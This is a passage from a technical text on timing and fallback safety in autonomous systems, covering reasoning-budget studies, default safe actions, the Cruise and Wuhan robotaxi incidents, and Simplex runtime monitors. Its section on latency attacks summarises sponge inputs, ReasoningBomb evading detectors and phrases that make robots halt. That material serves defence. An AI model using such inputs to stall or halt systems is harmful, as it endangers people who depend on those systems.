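The clock on the team's computer was wrong by about 3.5 s. To avoid timeouts, the program sent actions after less than 0.5 s, so it often made little use of the group planning. If each step allowed roughly 4 s, as these figures suggest, the robots lost most of their computing time unnecessarily. An error in the other direction could have been worse, because the program would have kept computing long after each deadline.

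The program presumably compared its computer's clock with a deadline set by the contest server. If it had instead counted the seconds since the request arrived, the two computers' clocks wouldn't have needed to match, though the count wouldn't have included the time the request spent on the network. Uhlir and colleagues add that most of their planned fallbacks weren't ready for the main contest. A team in that position has good reason to set cautious time limits.

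The team's earlier program limited its route search to 2,500 steps rather than by time. Clock errors don't affect this limit, but how long 2,500 steps take depends on the computer. Developers of language models often set a similar limit on tokens.

### Cutting off a model's reasoning

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a test built around a timeout. The agent plays three games, in which it crosses a road, steers a growing snake, and cooks with a scripted partner. Each game moves on after a fixed number of tokens, and if the agent has produced no action by then, the game applies a default. The agent keeps going in the same direction in the road and snake games, and stands still in the cooking game.

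An agent based on DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length, scored 0.92 out of 1 when it had 32,000 tokens per step but only 0.05 when it had 4,000. Some of its plans were out of date by the time it carried them out. In one game, the snake had moved while the model was reasoning, and the old plan drove it into a wall. A quicker agent based on DeepSeek V3 stayed within its budget and scored about the same at every speed, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.

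Cutting R1 off at the budget produced a score of 0.01, compared with 0.39 for the quicker agent, because R1 usually hadn't produced an action by then. A system that puts a timeout on a reasoning model therefore needs a separate source for the action that follows.

AgileThinker, the design that Wen and colleagues propose, provides one by running two models in parallel. The first plans without interruption. The second starts shortly before each step ends, reads the latest state of the game and the first model's unfinished reasoning, and picks an action. AgileThinker's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 over the same range of speeds.

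The second model's time limit could be too short or too long. With only 500 tokens, the model couldn't make good use of the plan. When the limit was too long, it finished early and sat idle while the planner was still producing useful reasoning. The best limit was about 5,000 tokens in the road game and 2,000 in the other two games, close to the most that the second model used without a limit.

At the speed Wen and colleagues measured, about 0.047 s per token, even the tightest setting of 4,000 tokens gives the agent more than three minutes per step, which is longer than most emergencies allow.

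### Training a model to stop in time

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested much tighter limits in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to play Snake and Frogger, in which a frog crosses lanes of traffic. The games moved on after as few as 50 tokens, which take 0.8 s at the 64 tokens a second that Tang and colleagues used.

Schneider and colleagues compared several ways of training the model. One version learned in games that paused until it acted, with no cap on its reasoning. Another had a hard cap on its reasoning and had to output an action before each update, both in training and in the test. For their own method, they trained the model in games that kept running while it reasoned, fed it each new state as it did so, and shortened the interval between updates in stages, starting from 1,600 tokens.

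The test was a Frogger task that the model had not trained on, in which the frog had to cross the road and return to its starting square. A run could end in a win, an inaction error (a car hit the frog while the model was still reasoning) or a logic error (the model made a fatal move).

| Tokens per update | Version | Inaction error | Logic error | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | No cap | 50.8% | 0% | 49.2% |
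| | Hard cap | 0% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| | Trained for real time | 3.4% | 2.0% | 94.6% |
| 200 | No cap | 92.0% | 0% | 8.0% |
| | Hard cap | 0% | 72.2% | 27.8% |
| | Trained for real time | 5.3% | 2.9% | 91.8% |
| 100 | No cap | 99.7% | 0% | 0.3% |
| | Hard cap | 0% | 72.7% | 27.3% |
| | Trained for real time | 11.6% | 0.1% | 88.3% |
| 50 | No cap | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| | Hard cap | 0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
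| | Trained for real time | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

The hard cap eliminated inaction errors because the model had to act before every update. Part of the rise in logic errors came from counting deaths differently, since a frog that would have died while waiting now died while moving. The win rate is a better measure, and at 50 tokens the cap raised it from zero to 24%. At 400 tokens, the capped model won slightly more often than the one trained for real time. A hard cap seems to work well as long as the reasoning fits within it, and in this task the reasoning stopped fitting somewhere between 400 and 200 tokens.

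Schneider and colleagues' method produced far fewer inaction errors than no cap, and at 200 tokens or fewer it produced far fewer logic errors than the hard cap. But at 50 tokens the model still failed to act in time in 19% of runs. Because training makes overruns rarer but doesn't rule them out, a vehicle using such a model would still need a timer and a default action as backup, a combination Schneider and colleagues did not test.

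Their separate tests in Snake show where the gains came from. On tasks the model had trained on, feeding it new states as it reasoned raised the score from 0.56 to 0.94 at 200 tokens per update, but only from 0.55 to 0.60 at 50, presumably because the model had too little time to think about the new information. Tightening the limit in stages then raised the score at 50 tokens to 0.85 and made no difference at 200.

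AgileThinker earned an average of only 18% of the reward on unseen tasks in these games. With so few tokens between updates, its second model probably had little finished reasoning to read. All these results come from one small model in two simple games. Tightening the limit in stages also requires a world whose speed the trainer can control, so a robot would have to learn this way in simulation.

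### Asking a model to hurry

Telling a model to be quick does not enforce a time limit. In Gomoku, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the 10 s limit in its reasoning and overran it anyway. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways of limiting a model's reasoning by how strong a guarantee they give. In one study it cites, telling models to reason concisely cut the length of their answers by about 48%. In another, adjusting the model itself cut its reasoning on school mathematics problems from 741 tokens to 225, with almost no loss of accuracy. Neither method sets a maximum, which requires something outside the model to count the tokens and end the output.

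Shortening a model's average running time is enough to cut a company's computing bill, but a safety rule depends on the maximum, especially if somebody is trying to make the model overrun.

### Inputs that slow a system down on purpose

Two inputs of the same size can require very different amounts of computing. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker can exploit this with inputs designed to use as much time and energy as possible. These inputs often made language models take about 30 times as long. A 50-character text raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator from 1 ms to 6 s. Image classifiers were much harder to slow down because they do nearly the same computing for every picture, and the attack raised their energy use by only 1–3%.

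Other parts of a vision system are more vulnerable. A driving system has to compare and track the objects it detects, so its work grows with the number of objects that seem to be there. According to Gu and colleagues, an attack called SlowTrack slowed object tracking by a factor of 454 on average but the whole camera system by a factor of only 28. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) cites a crash rate of 95% for vehicles under this attack, presumably in simulation.

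The two factors differ because tracking is normally a small part of the work. If one step takes a share $f$ of the normal running time and an attack slows that step by a factor $A$, the whole system slows by a factor of

$$1 + f(A - 1)$$

Suppose tracking takes 0.07 s of the 0.7 s that the warehouse vehicle spends on detection and decision, so $f$ is 0.1. If an attack slows tracking fivefold, the total rises to 0.98 s, just inside the deadline of 1.0 s. If it slows tracking thirtyfold, the total rises to 2.7 s, by which time the vehicle has hit the person. The fivefold slowdown, harmless here, could be disastrous for a machine with less time to spare.

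Reasoning models are an easier target because the length of their output depends on what they read. Gu and colleagues cite a report of a single innocent-looking prompt that made a model produce tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. At 64 tokens a second, 20,000 tokens take more than five minutes. *OverThink* (2025) notes that unusually long outputs can also delay other users' requests in the queue.

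Shumailov and colleagues point out that a worst-case input may also turn up by chance, without an attacker, and recommend using sponge examples in ordinary safety tests.

### What a cap achieves against an attacker

One defence is to detect malicious inputs and reject them, but attackers can adapt to the detector. Gu and colleagues report that ReasoningBomb, an attack on reasoning models, got past three types of detector in more than 98% of cases. A cap ends the computation at a set limit without having to recognise an attack, so the attacker can't cause a longer delay in the step it covers. Shumailov and colleagues proposed that engineers measure how long ordinary inputs take, set a cut-off, and return an error message for any input that exceeds it.

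The cap has to apply before the slow step, because limiting how many results a step produces may not shorten the step itself. A defence called TrackShield shortens tracking by limiting how many objects enter the tracker and removing those that are probably not real. In tests on a small onboard computer, it cut tracking time under the SlowTrack attack from 140 ms to 6 ms per image, and the share of images that took longer than 50 ms fell from 100% to 0.7%. But TrackShield didn't restore the accuracy of the tracking, and in a version that re-identifies objects before the cap applies, re-identification alone still took almost 11 s.

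Training can also help here. *Can't Slow me Down*, which describes itself as the first specialised defence for object detectors, trained a detector to resist such attacks. This raised the detector's speed under attack from 13 to 43 images a second.

A cap worsens results on legitimate inputs that need more than it allows. Gu and colleagues describe a cap of 10 objects per image that removed nearly all the false objects in four attacks, but a camera on a busy pavement may capture more than 10 real people. Another cap almost eliminated the slowdown, but one system using it kept only 42% of its detections when nobody was attacking it. If a cap discards the person in front of the vehicle, the system misses that person entirely instead of detecting them late.

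An attacker can also delay several steps at once, keeping each just below its cap. If detection, tracking and planning each have a cap of 0.4 s, the warehouse vehicle can take 1.2 s without exceeding any of them and miss its 1.0 s deadline. The vehicle therefore needs a cap on the total time as well as on each step. Gu and colleagues found no published defence shown to limit such an attack across a whole system.

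A cap prevents the attacker from delaying the vehicle indefinitely, but it also lets the attacker trigger the vehicle's default action by making the timeout expire. If the default is an emergency stop, anyone who can slow the planner enough can stop the vehicle. The planner normally takes 0.3 s, so slowing it by a factor of about 1.7 would reach the 0.5 s limit. The clock starts only when the vehicle detects a danger, so the attacker would also need a false alarm or a real person.

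Stopping by default is usually a good choice, because a vehicle that stops 0.2 m from a person does much less harm than one that hits them, but it is a worse choice if the vehicle stops in front of an ambulance. Attackers can also trigger the default directly, without slowing the system down. Gu and colleagues cite an attack in which short, safety-sounding phrases made robots halt in up to 98.3% of attempts.

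The operator can make this attack harder without giving up the timeout. If the timeout normally expires in 10 of 1,000 detections and then expires ten times in a row at the same corner, the vehicle is probably faulty or under attack, and someone should investigate. Driving more slowly also helps, because at 1 m/s the limit can be 3 s, and the attacker has to slow the planner tenfold to trigger the stop. But sponge examples have slowed language models thirtyfold, so the designer should choose a default that does little harm even if an attacker decides when to trigger it.

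## Default safe actions

Designers choose a default safe action in advance so that the system can act without further computation when a timeout expires, when it cannot decide, or when part of it has failed. For example, the warehouse vehicle brakes to a halt, and the lane-keeping car stops with its hazard lights on if its driver doesn't respond.

In automated driving, a default safe action aims for a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state meant for a vehicle that cannot continue its trip. SAE, an engineering association, defines the term in J3016, its standard vocabulary for driving automation. The name is misleading because, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the definition requires only a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest risk available. J3016 also states that safety is outside its scope. A car stopped in the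 middle lane may therefore meet the definition, as a car on the hard shoulder does.

### Systems that may stop and systems that must keep working

Stopping is a sensible default only if the stopped state is safer than the running one, which is true of a conveyor belt or a warehouse vehicle but not of an aircraft in flight or a ventilator that is breathing for a patient. Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can stop safely after a fault, and fail-operational if it has to keep working.

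An aircraft's default safe action is therefore a reduced form of normal flight that lasts until landing. Suppose a light aircraft's only engine fails at 2,000 m, and the aircraft can glide 10 m for every metre of height it loses. It then has to reach a landing place within 20 km. At 35 m/s, gliding that far takes about nine and a half minutes, and the pilot or autopilot has to steer throughout.

Keeping a system running takes more equipment than stopping it. If two computers disagree, the system can detect that one is wrong, but not which one. That is enough to stop a conveyor belt. An aircraft has to keep flying, so it needs at least a third computer, which lets it follow the two that agree. The backup also has to last longer. A car may need its brakes and steering for another 10 s after a fault, while an airliner may be three hours from a runway. If both backups fail at the same constant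 rate, the airliner's is about 1,000 times as likely to fail before the airliner lands as the car's is before the car stops.

Whether a machine can safely stop may depend on where it is. A car can stop on a quiet street, but on a level crossing it has to keep going until it has cleared the rails. Similarly, a software agent that sorts photographs can halt at any moment, but one that runs a greenhouse's heating on a frosty night can't.

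### Four conditions for a default

A default safe action must be available when the system needs it and must not depend on the part that failed. It must be safe in the current surroundings and remain safe when many systems take it at once. Designers can test each condition separately.

A system's default safe action can become unreachable before anything goes wrong. Suppose a car's default is to stop on the hard shoulder, and it drives onto a 2 km bridge that has none. After a certain fault, its sensors stay reliable for 30 s, long enough to travel 600 m at 20 m/s. The car therefore has no working default for that fault on the first 1,400 m of the bridge. Designers can test for this by assuming a fault at each point on the route and checking whether the car could complete the default with its remaining capabilities. If it couldn't, they need a second default, such as stopping in the lane,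 or a rule that keeps the car off the bridge.

*Independent of the failure.* Here designers list everything that the default needs and remove the failed part:

| Default | Cameras fail | Radio link fails | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake without steering | works | works | works |
| Pull over to the kerb | fails | works | fails |
| Ask a remote worker | fails | fails | works |

Braking does best on this test because it needs the fewest working parts. The test is harder to pass when every part works but the system's assessment of the situation is wrong. If a car's software has misidentified what the car hit, any default that relies on that identification will repeat the mistake.

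The default action should be safe where the system is at the time. Designers should test it in the worst situations the system may get into, such as being stopped in a fast lane, at the exit of a fire station or, as in Austin, halfway through a U-turn in front of an ambulance.

*Safe when many systems take it.* If each of 1,000 cars stops for 10 minutes once every 100 hours, fewer than two are stopped in the road at any time, on average. If one fault stops all 1,000 and crews can clear 50 an hour, the last car waits 20 hours. Tests on single cars will not reveal this problem, so designers should ask how many systems each trigger could affect at once. A flat tyre affects one car, but a bad software update can affect them all, and the San Francisco blackout affected hundreds.

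### The Cruise accident of 2 October 2023

An empty car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a woman in San Francisco and stopped. It then dragged her along the road while carrying out a manoeuvre that its designers had intended as a safety measure.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine the company's dealings with regulators. An engineering consultancy, Exponent, looked for the technical causes. Cruise (2024) released the lawyers' report in a filing with California's utilities commission. The timeline below follows Koopman, who combined the lawyers' findings with Exponent's:

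| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −9.2 s | Accelerating | The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver, side by side, have left a traffic light and are heading for an empty crosswalk |
| −7.9 s | 5.5 mph | The woman enters the crosswalk against the pedestrian signal |
| −5.3 s | 13.5 mph | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and enters the Nissan's |
| −4.7 s | | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in front of the Nissan |
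| −2.9 s | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −2.0 s | | The robotaxi loses track of her, apart from brief detections until −0.3 s |
| −0.78 s | 18.4 mph | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 ft ahead |
| −0.41 s | | The robotaxi's software predicts a collision |
| −0.25 s | 19.1 mph | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | 18.6 mph | The front bumper hits her; the software records a side impact |
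| 0.23 s | | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | 0 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 s | | It starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| 5.8 s | | Wheel slip makes the software slow the car down |
| 8.8 s | 0 | Final stop, about 20 ft further on |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided the woman if it had started braking when she entered its lane. By a rough calculation, the car needed 4.2 m to stop when braking at 8 m/s² and had 6.6 m, which left about 0.3 s to detect the danger and decide what to do. It took 0.37 s to predict the collision and another 0.16 s to send the command, so the first failure was late detection.

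However, the car had earlier warning signs. At −4.8 s, its predictions for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not account for that possibility. The car also kept accelerating for the 2.6 s that she was in its lane, because it predicted that she would leave in time. She did, but the extra 8 mph gave the car less time to respond when she came back.

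### How a side impact led to a pullover

The robotaxi stopped within two seconds of the impact. If it had stayed there, the woman would still have been severely injured, but the car would not have dragged her.

The car moved off one-twentieth of a second later, because the software had classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over makes some sense after a glancing blow, since the car can probably still drive and is in other people's way. Exponent attributed the misclassification partly to the car's own body, which partly blocked the lidar's view of the woman in the last moments. An error in the car's map also helped to trigger the manoeuvre. A camera on the left side captured her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

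The car had braked because its software treated an unidentified obstacle as a possible person. That assumption should also have kept the car from moving again, but the software dropped it as soon as the car stopped, much as Uber's software in Tempe discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the object's label changed.

The car reached 7.7 mph during the pullover. The woman's body held back the left front wheel, which spun at perhaps 20 mph. The resulting wheel slip put the car into a degraded mode in which it slowed to a halt. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 ft. The dragging ended because a crude rule stopped the car when a wheel slipped, without needing to identify the cause.

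The car could easily pull over, and no other car was involved in the decision. But pulling over depended on an assessment of the collision, and that assessment had just gone wrong. It was also about the most dangerous thing the car could do in its surroundings.

### Why Koopman finds the minimal risk strategy inadequate

Exponent found no hardware or software failure. Koopman takes this as evidence of a functional insufficiency, which in engineering means that a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. Exponent also conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

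Koopman mainly argues that the scene after a collision is too varied and uncertain for an automatic manoeuvre. He says a car should locate every pedestrian and cyclist, including anyone underneath it, before it moves at all. If it can't, it should wait briefly for a remote worker. Cruise's contractors in Arizona had video and sound from the car within 5 s of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. According to the lawyers' interviews, the contractors saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet and could hear the bumps.

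Waiting for a worker's approval might not have prevented the pullover. The contractors described the accident as a "minor collision", which led Cruise to give it too low a severity rating for almost two hours. A worker who thought the collision was minor could have approved the pullover. Staying stopped would have been the right action, because firefighters and police arrived within about eight minutes and asked for the car to stay where it was while they freed the pedestrian.

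The harm from waiting was also tiny compared with the possible harm from moving. Suppose dragging a person does as much harm as blocking a lane for 10,000 hours, and a remote worker needs one minute to look at the scene. Moving at once is then worthwhile only if the chance that somebody is under the car is below 1 in 600,000, and no car's software can justify an estimate that low just after the car has hit an unidentified object.

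Koopman suspects that public anger about stranded robotaxis had pushed Cruise to get its cars out of the way quickly. His guess is plausible, because a line of Cruise cars had blocked streets in the North Beach district two months earlier.

His criticism applies more to how Cruise ranked its options than to stopping itself. The car had already stopped once, then moved again to stop at the kerb. A definition that requires only a stable stop doesn't help designers choose between staying in place and pulling over.

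California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of not disclosing the pullover and the dragging. The lawyers concluded that Cruise had played, or tried to play, the full video at its first meetings with regulators, but that poor internet connections had probably disrupted it at three of them and that nobody had pointed out the dragging. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. Koopman thinks the handling of the disclosure did more than the accident to shut the company down. He also advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible. Parts of Exponent's report are heavily redacted.

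### The Wuhan stoppage of 31 March 2026

Cruise's car did harm because it moved after stopping. In Wuhan, the trouble was that cars stopped and stayed put.

At about 8:57 pm on a Tuesday, Wuhan's traffic police began receiving calls about cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, standing in the road (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). Videos showed the cars on main roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing while other drivers steered around them. A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The Wuhan fleet has about 400 cars, according to the Hong Kong news site Sing Tao Headline (2026), though other estimates are higher.

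The doors opened, but some passengers didn't dare to get out into fast traffic. HK01 (2026), another Hong Kong outlet, reports that one man's car stopped in the middle of an elevated road with lorries passing on both sides. The emergency button didn't connect him to anyone, and each call he made from the car's screen disconnected. After nearly two hours the car drove itself to the shoulder, and he stayed inside until police and an Apollo Go driver arrived at about 11 pm. FintecDaily (2026), a Chinese news site, reports that another passenger waited ten minutes, then reached an operator within seconds and walked away.

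Police reported no injuries, but accounts differ on whether there were collisions. Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, states that there were none, while NOWnews (2026), a Taiwanese site, reports that other vehicles hit several cars from behind.

### No published cause

On the night, the police blamed a "system failure". By late July, neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), and FintecDaily still found no disclosure in early September. So it is unknown whether the cars carried out a default action their designers had planned.

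Three explanations are in circulation, and they have different implications:

| Explanation | Who gives it | Was the stop a planned default? |
|---|---|---|
| The cars lost their link to Baidu's servers and took their minimal risk action | A commentary on the Chinese portal iFeng, which names no source | Yes |
| Baidu's engineers ordered the cars to stop where they were, to collect data | NOWnews, which credits a preliminary finding to Nikkei Asia and Reuters | No, it was a command |
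| Something unexpected triggered a safety self-check | An unnamed industry insider, in several Chinese outlets | Probably |

The first explanation, from iFeng (2026), fits this section's subject best, which is a reason to be careful with it. Two details are consistent with it, but they are just as consistent with an order from Baidu. The flashing hazard lights suggest that the cars still had power and some working software, and the car that drove itself to the shoulder could evidently still drive, at least by then.

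If the lost link was the cause, the default passed one test, because stopping didn't need the link. It failed two others, because a lane of an elevated road is a bad place to stop and one fault affected a hundred cars at once. Calling for help may also have depended on whatever had failed. If engineers ordered the stop, the main lesson would be about who may send a command to a whole fleet and what the cars should check before they obey it. A car could reasonably reject an order to stop in a fast lane just to collect data.

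Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service the next day, and the authorities acted without waiting for a public explanation. In April, three government bodies met officials from cities with robotaxis and demanded a full safety review, Infobae reports. The government also froze new licences, which stopped every robotaxi company from adding cars, starting trials or moving into new cities. The Straits Times reports that officials completed the review in late June and then gradually resumed licensing in some cities. By 3 August, passengers could again hail Apollo Go cars in three districts of Wuhan, according to iFeng (2026).

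A draft of a compulsory national standard may matter more in the long run. As iFeng describes it, an automated car that has an unstable connection or gets no remote help must choose a reasonable course of action with its own on-board systems, and may not leave the problem to remote workers. The standard would legally require the car's response to be independent of the failed part, at least when that part is a radio link. It would not rule out stopping in the lane unless regulators decide that this is unreasonable.

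### The American regulator's letter of July 2026

On 8 July, Jonathan Morrison, the head of the US agency NHTSA, wrote an open letter to the developers of driverless cars about how robotaxis affect emergency crews (NHTSA, 2026). He cites cases in which cars drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

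Morrison calls this a functional insufficiency, the same term that Koopman applies to the Cruise car. Morrison also rejects the defence that such scenes are rare "edge cases". He writes that a driverless car must support the crews and "get out of the way". He asked developers to put their resources into the problem immediately and said the agency would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

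The letter is a call to action and contains no new rule, technical requirement or deadline for improving the cars. Morrison writes that the agency will keep using its enforcement powers against developers who don't address significant safety concerns. According to NHTSA's accompanying announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the agency has also started work on national performance standards for automated vehicles and on its first major guidance for their developers since 2017.

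"Get out of the way" is a reasonable demand, but meeting it sometimes takes more than stopping. The letter doesn't address the risk that a developer could respond by making cars quicker to move off after a stop, which is what went wrong in San Francisco in 2023.

### Always stop, or let the surroundings decide?

The best argument for always stopping is that engineers can check it. Testing the brakes at 10 speeds, on five road surfaces and with four loads, would take 200 runs on a test track. To test a pullover, engineers would also have to vary the road layout and the positions of other people. With 20 layouts and 50 arrangements of people, that would take 200,000 runs and still leave out some possible arrangements.

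Stopping also removes the car's kinetic energy, and with it most of the harm the car can do by itself. Even the slow pullover in San Francisco gave the car some of that energy again. A stopped car can still hurt someone, for example if its wheel is on their leg, but moving the car further seldom helps.

However, a car that always stops where it is could block an elevated lane or an ambulance's path. A default that depends on the surroundings could avoid this, but the car would have to recognise where it is and who is nearby, then compare its options, and those steps may have just failed or run out of time. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times in November 2026, gives a small example. A Waymo was following a police officer's directions at a junction when something briefly hid the officer from view,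 and a collision followed. The car had understood the situation, but its understanding depended on keeping the officer in view.

To see how accurate the recognition has to be, suppose a fleet makes 10,000 default stops. In 500, staying put blocks somebody who urgently needs to pass, causing 20 units of harm each time. In 10 others, moving off would run over or drag a person, causing 10,000 units of harm each time.

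| Policy | Harm from blocking | Harm from moving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Always move off | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Move off unless the car detects a person at risk; it misses 1 in 5 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| The same; it misses 1 in 50 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The selective car does better than the one that always stays if it misses fewer than 1 in 10 of the people at risk. These ten cases include people underneath the car, where its sensors work worst, so this is harder than in ordinary traffic, where a modern detector should manage it easily. If the car also overcautiously stays put in half of the 500 blocking cases, the threshold falls to 1 in 20.

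Designers can set different policies for different kinds of stops. After any contact with an unidentified object, the car should stay where it is until a person has looked at the scene, because its picture of the surroundings is least reliable then. The stopped car may still block an ambulance behind it, so emergency crews need a way to move the car themselves, as the police officer did in Austin.

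For other faults, the car can do the difficult part, choosing where to stop, before the fault occurs. While everything is working, it can store the next good stopping place and update it every few hundred metres. When a fault occurs, the car needs only enough steering and sensing to get there, and it can stop immediately if it can't. The stored place may no longer be free if, for example, a lorry has parked in the lay-by since the map was last updated, so the car still needs to check that there is room.

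This would have suited the cars on Wuhan's elevated roads if they really had lost only their connection. But if a hundred cars have all noted the same lay-by and it holds six, the other 94 will queue on the carriageway. To prevent this, the operator would have to assign the cars to different stopping places while the link still works.

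## Monitors that start a backup in time

A timeout starts the default action a fixed time after detection, which may be too late if detection was slow. A runtime monitor instead checks the system's state many times a second and starts the default action while there is still time for it to work.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, though *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the idea to about 1997.

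Simplex has three parts. The main controller does the job as well as it can, and may be too complex to prove safe. The backup controller does only what is needed to keep the system safe, and is simple enough to verify. The runtime monitor passes on the main controller's commands as long as the backup could still take over successfully afterwards. In the warehouse vehicle, the planner would be the main controller and full braking the backup.

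In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain that the safety proof covers only the monitor and the backup. The main controller can therefore be a neural network or a person, and engineers can change it without repeating the proof. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a monitor.

### Deriving the switching condition

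The derivation starts from the admissible states, which are the states that don't break the safety rule. For the warehouse vehicle, these are all the states in which it hasn't touched the person. In some admissible states, breaking the rule is already unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which hasn't hit the wall but can't avoid it.

The recoverable states are those from which the backup, starting now, would keep the system admissible from then on. A vehicle at distance $d$ from the person, moving at speed $v$ with brakes that slow it by $b$, is in a recoverable state if

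$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 2 m/s and 1 m/s², that is 2 m.

The monitor has to switch slightly before this boundary because it checks only at intervals, and the planner might speed up in between. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the usual solution, which is to shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the state could move in one interval. If the interval is $\tau$ and the vehicle can accelerate by at most $a$, the monitor must brake when

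$$d < v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v + a\tau)^2}{2b}$$

The first two terms are the distance the vehicle could cover before the next check, and the third is its stopping distance from the speed it could reach by then. With checks every 0.1 s and a maximum acceleration of 0.5 m/s², the threshold is 2.3 m.

Suppose the person is 4 m ahead and the vehicle detects them at 0.4 s. At 0.8 s the gap is 2.4 m and the monitor does nothing. At 0.9 s the gap is 2.2 m, so the monitor brakes and the vehicle stops 0.2 m short. This happens whether the planner takes 1.2 s to decide or never decides. With the monitor, hesitation can't cause the collision, though it can prevent a better response, such as steering around the person.

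Unlike the 0.5 s timeout, the monitor also stops the vehicle in time if detection takes 0.8 s. It still brakes at 0.9 s because its condition depends on distance and speed, not on when a timer started.

One formula is enough for a vehicle moving in a straight line, but an aircraft's recoverable region has many more dimensions. Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. Engineers can calculate a region in advance, but the result is often much smaller than the real one, so the monitor intervenes unnecessarily. The monitor can instead simulate the backup from the current state at every check, which works for more complex systems but becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the switching logic is still limited by how well engineers can describe the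 recoverable region.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design whose backup doesn't need to be verified in advance. Its monitor checks the proposed commands while the system is running, and designs of this type fall back on a stored safe sequence if the check takes too long. Mehmood and colleagues proved that the architecture is safe, and in a simulation it kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though their neural-network controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

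### When to hand control back

The monitor also needs a rule for ending the intervention. Hobbs and colleagues call a monitor unlatched if it returns control as soon as the system is back in the safe region, and latched if it waits for a separate release condition. An unlatched monitor could repeatedly brake the warehouse vehicle briefly and then return control to a planner still set to drive on, so the vehicle would approach the person in a series of jerks. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) avoids this with a dwell time, a minimum period under the backup that lets the system settle before the monitor switches back.

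Latching slows the vehicle's progress. Suppose the vehicle normally travels at 2 m/s, stops in 2 s, waits for 2 s and needs 4 s to get back to normal speed. It covers 6 m in those 8 s. If somebody crosses 2 m ahead of it every 10 s, it makes an emergency stop each time and covers 10 m between crossings, so it averages 1 m/s, half its normal speed.

At a steady 1 m/s, the threshold falls from 2.3 m to about 0.65 m, and the vehicle would make the same progress without any emergency stops. The main controller should therefore take the monitor's threshold into account when it plans, although the safety proof doesn't require this.

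### A following distance with the response time built in

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) applies similar reasoning to traffic. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua, of the driving-technology company Mobileye, published it in 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Its rules require a car to keep a safe distance, not cut in recklessly, not insist on its right of way, be careful where its view is blocked, and avoid any crash it can without causing another.

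The safe distance behind another car is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $v_r$ | speed of the rear car | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
| $v_f$ | speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| $\rho$ | response time of the rear car | 0.5 s or 1.5 s |
| $a$ | hardest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 2 m/s² |
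| $b_{\min}$ | braking that the rear car will at least apply afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| $b_{\max}$ | hardest braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

The first three terms match the warehouse condition, with the response time in place of the checking interval. The last term subtracts the front car's stopping distance. If the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear car must start braking within its response time.

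With a response time of 0.5 s, the safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m. With 1.5 s, it is 30 + 2.25 + 66.1 − 25 = 73.4 m. The extra second adds 33 m. The car would cover 20 m of that at its original speed, and the other 13 m come from the assumption that it might be accelerating until it responds.

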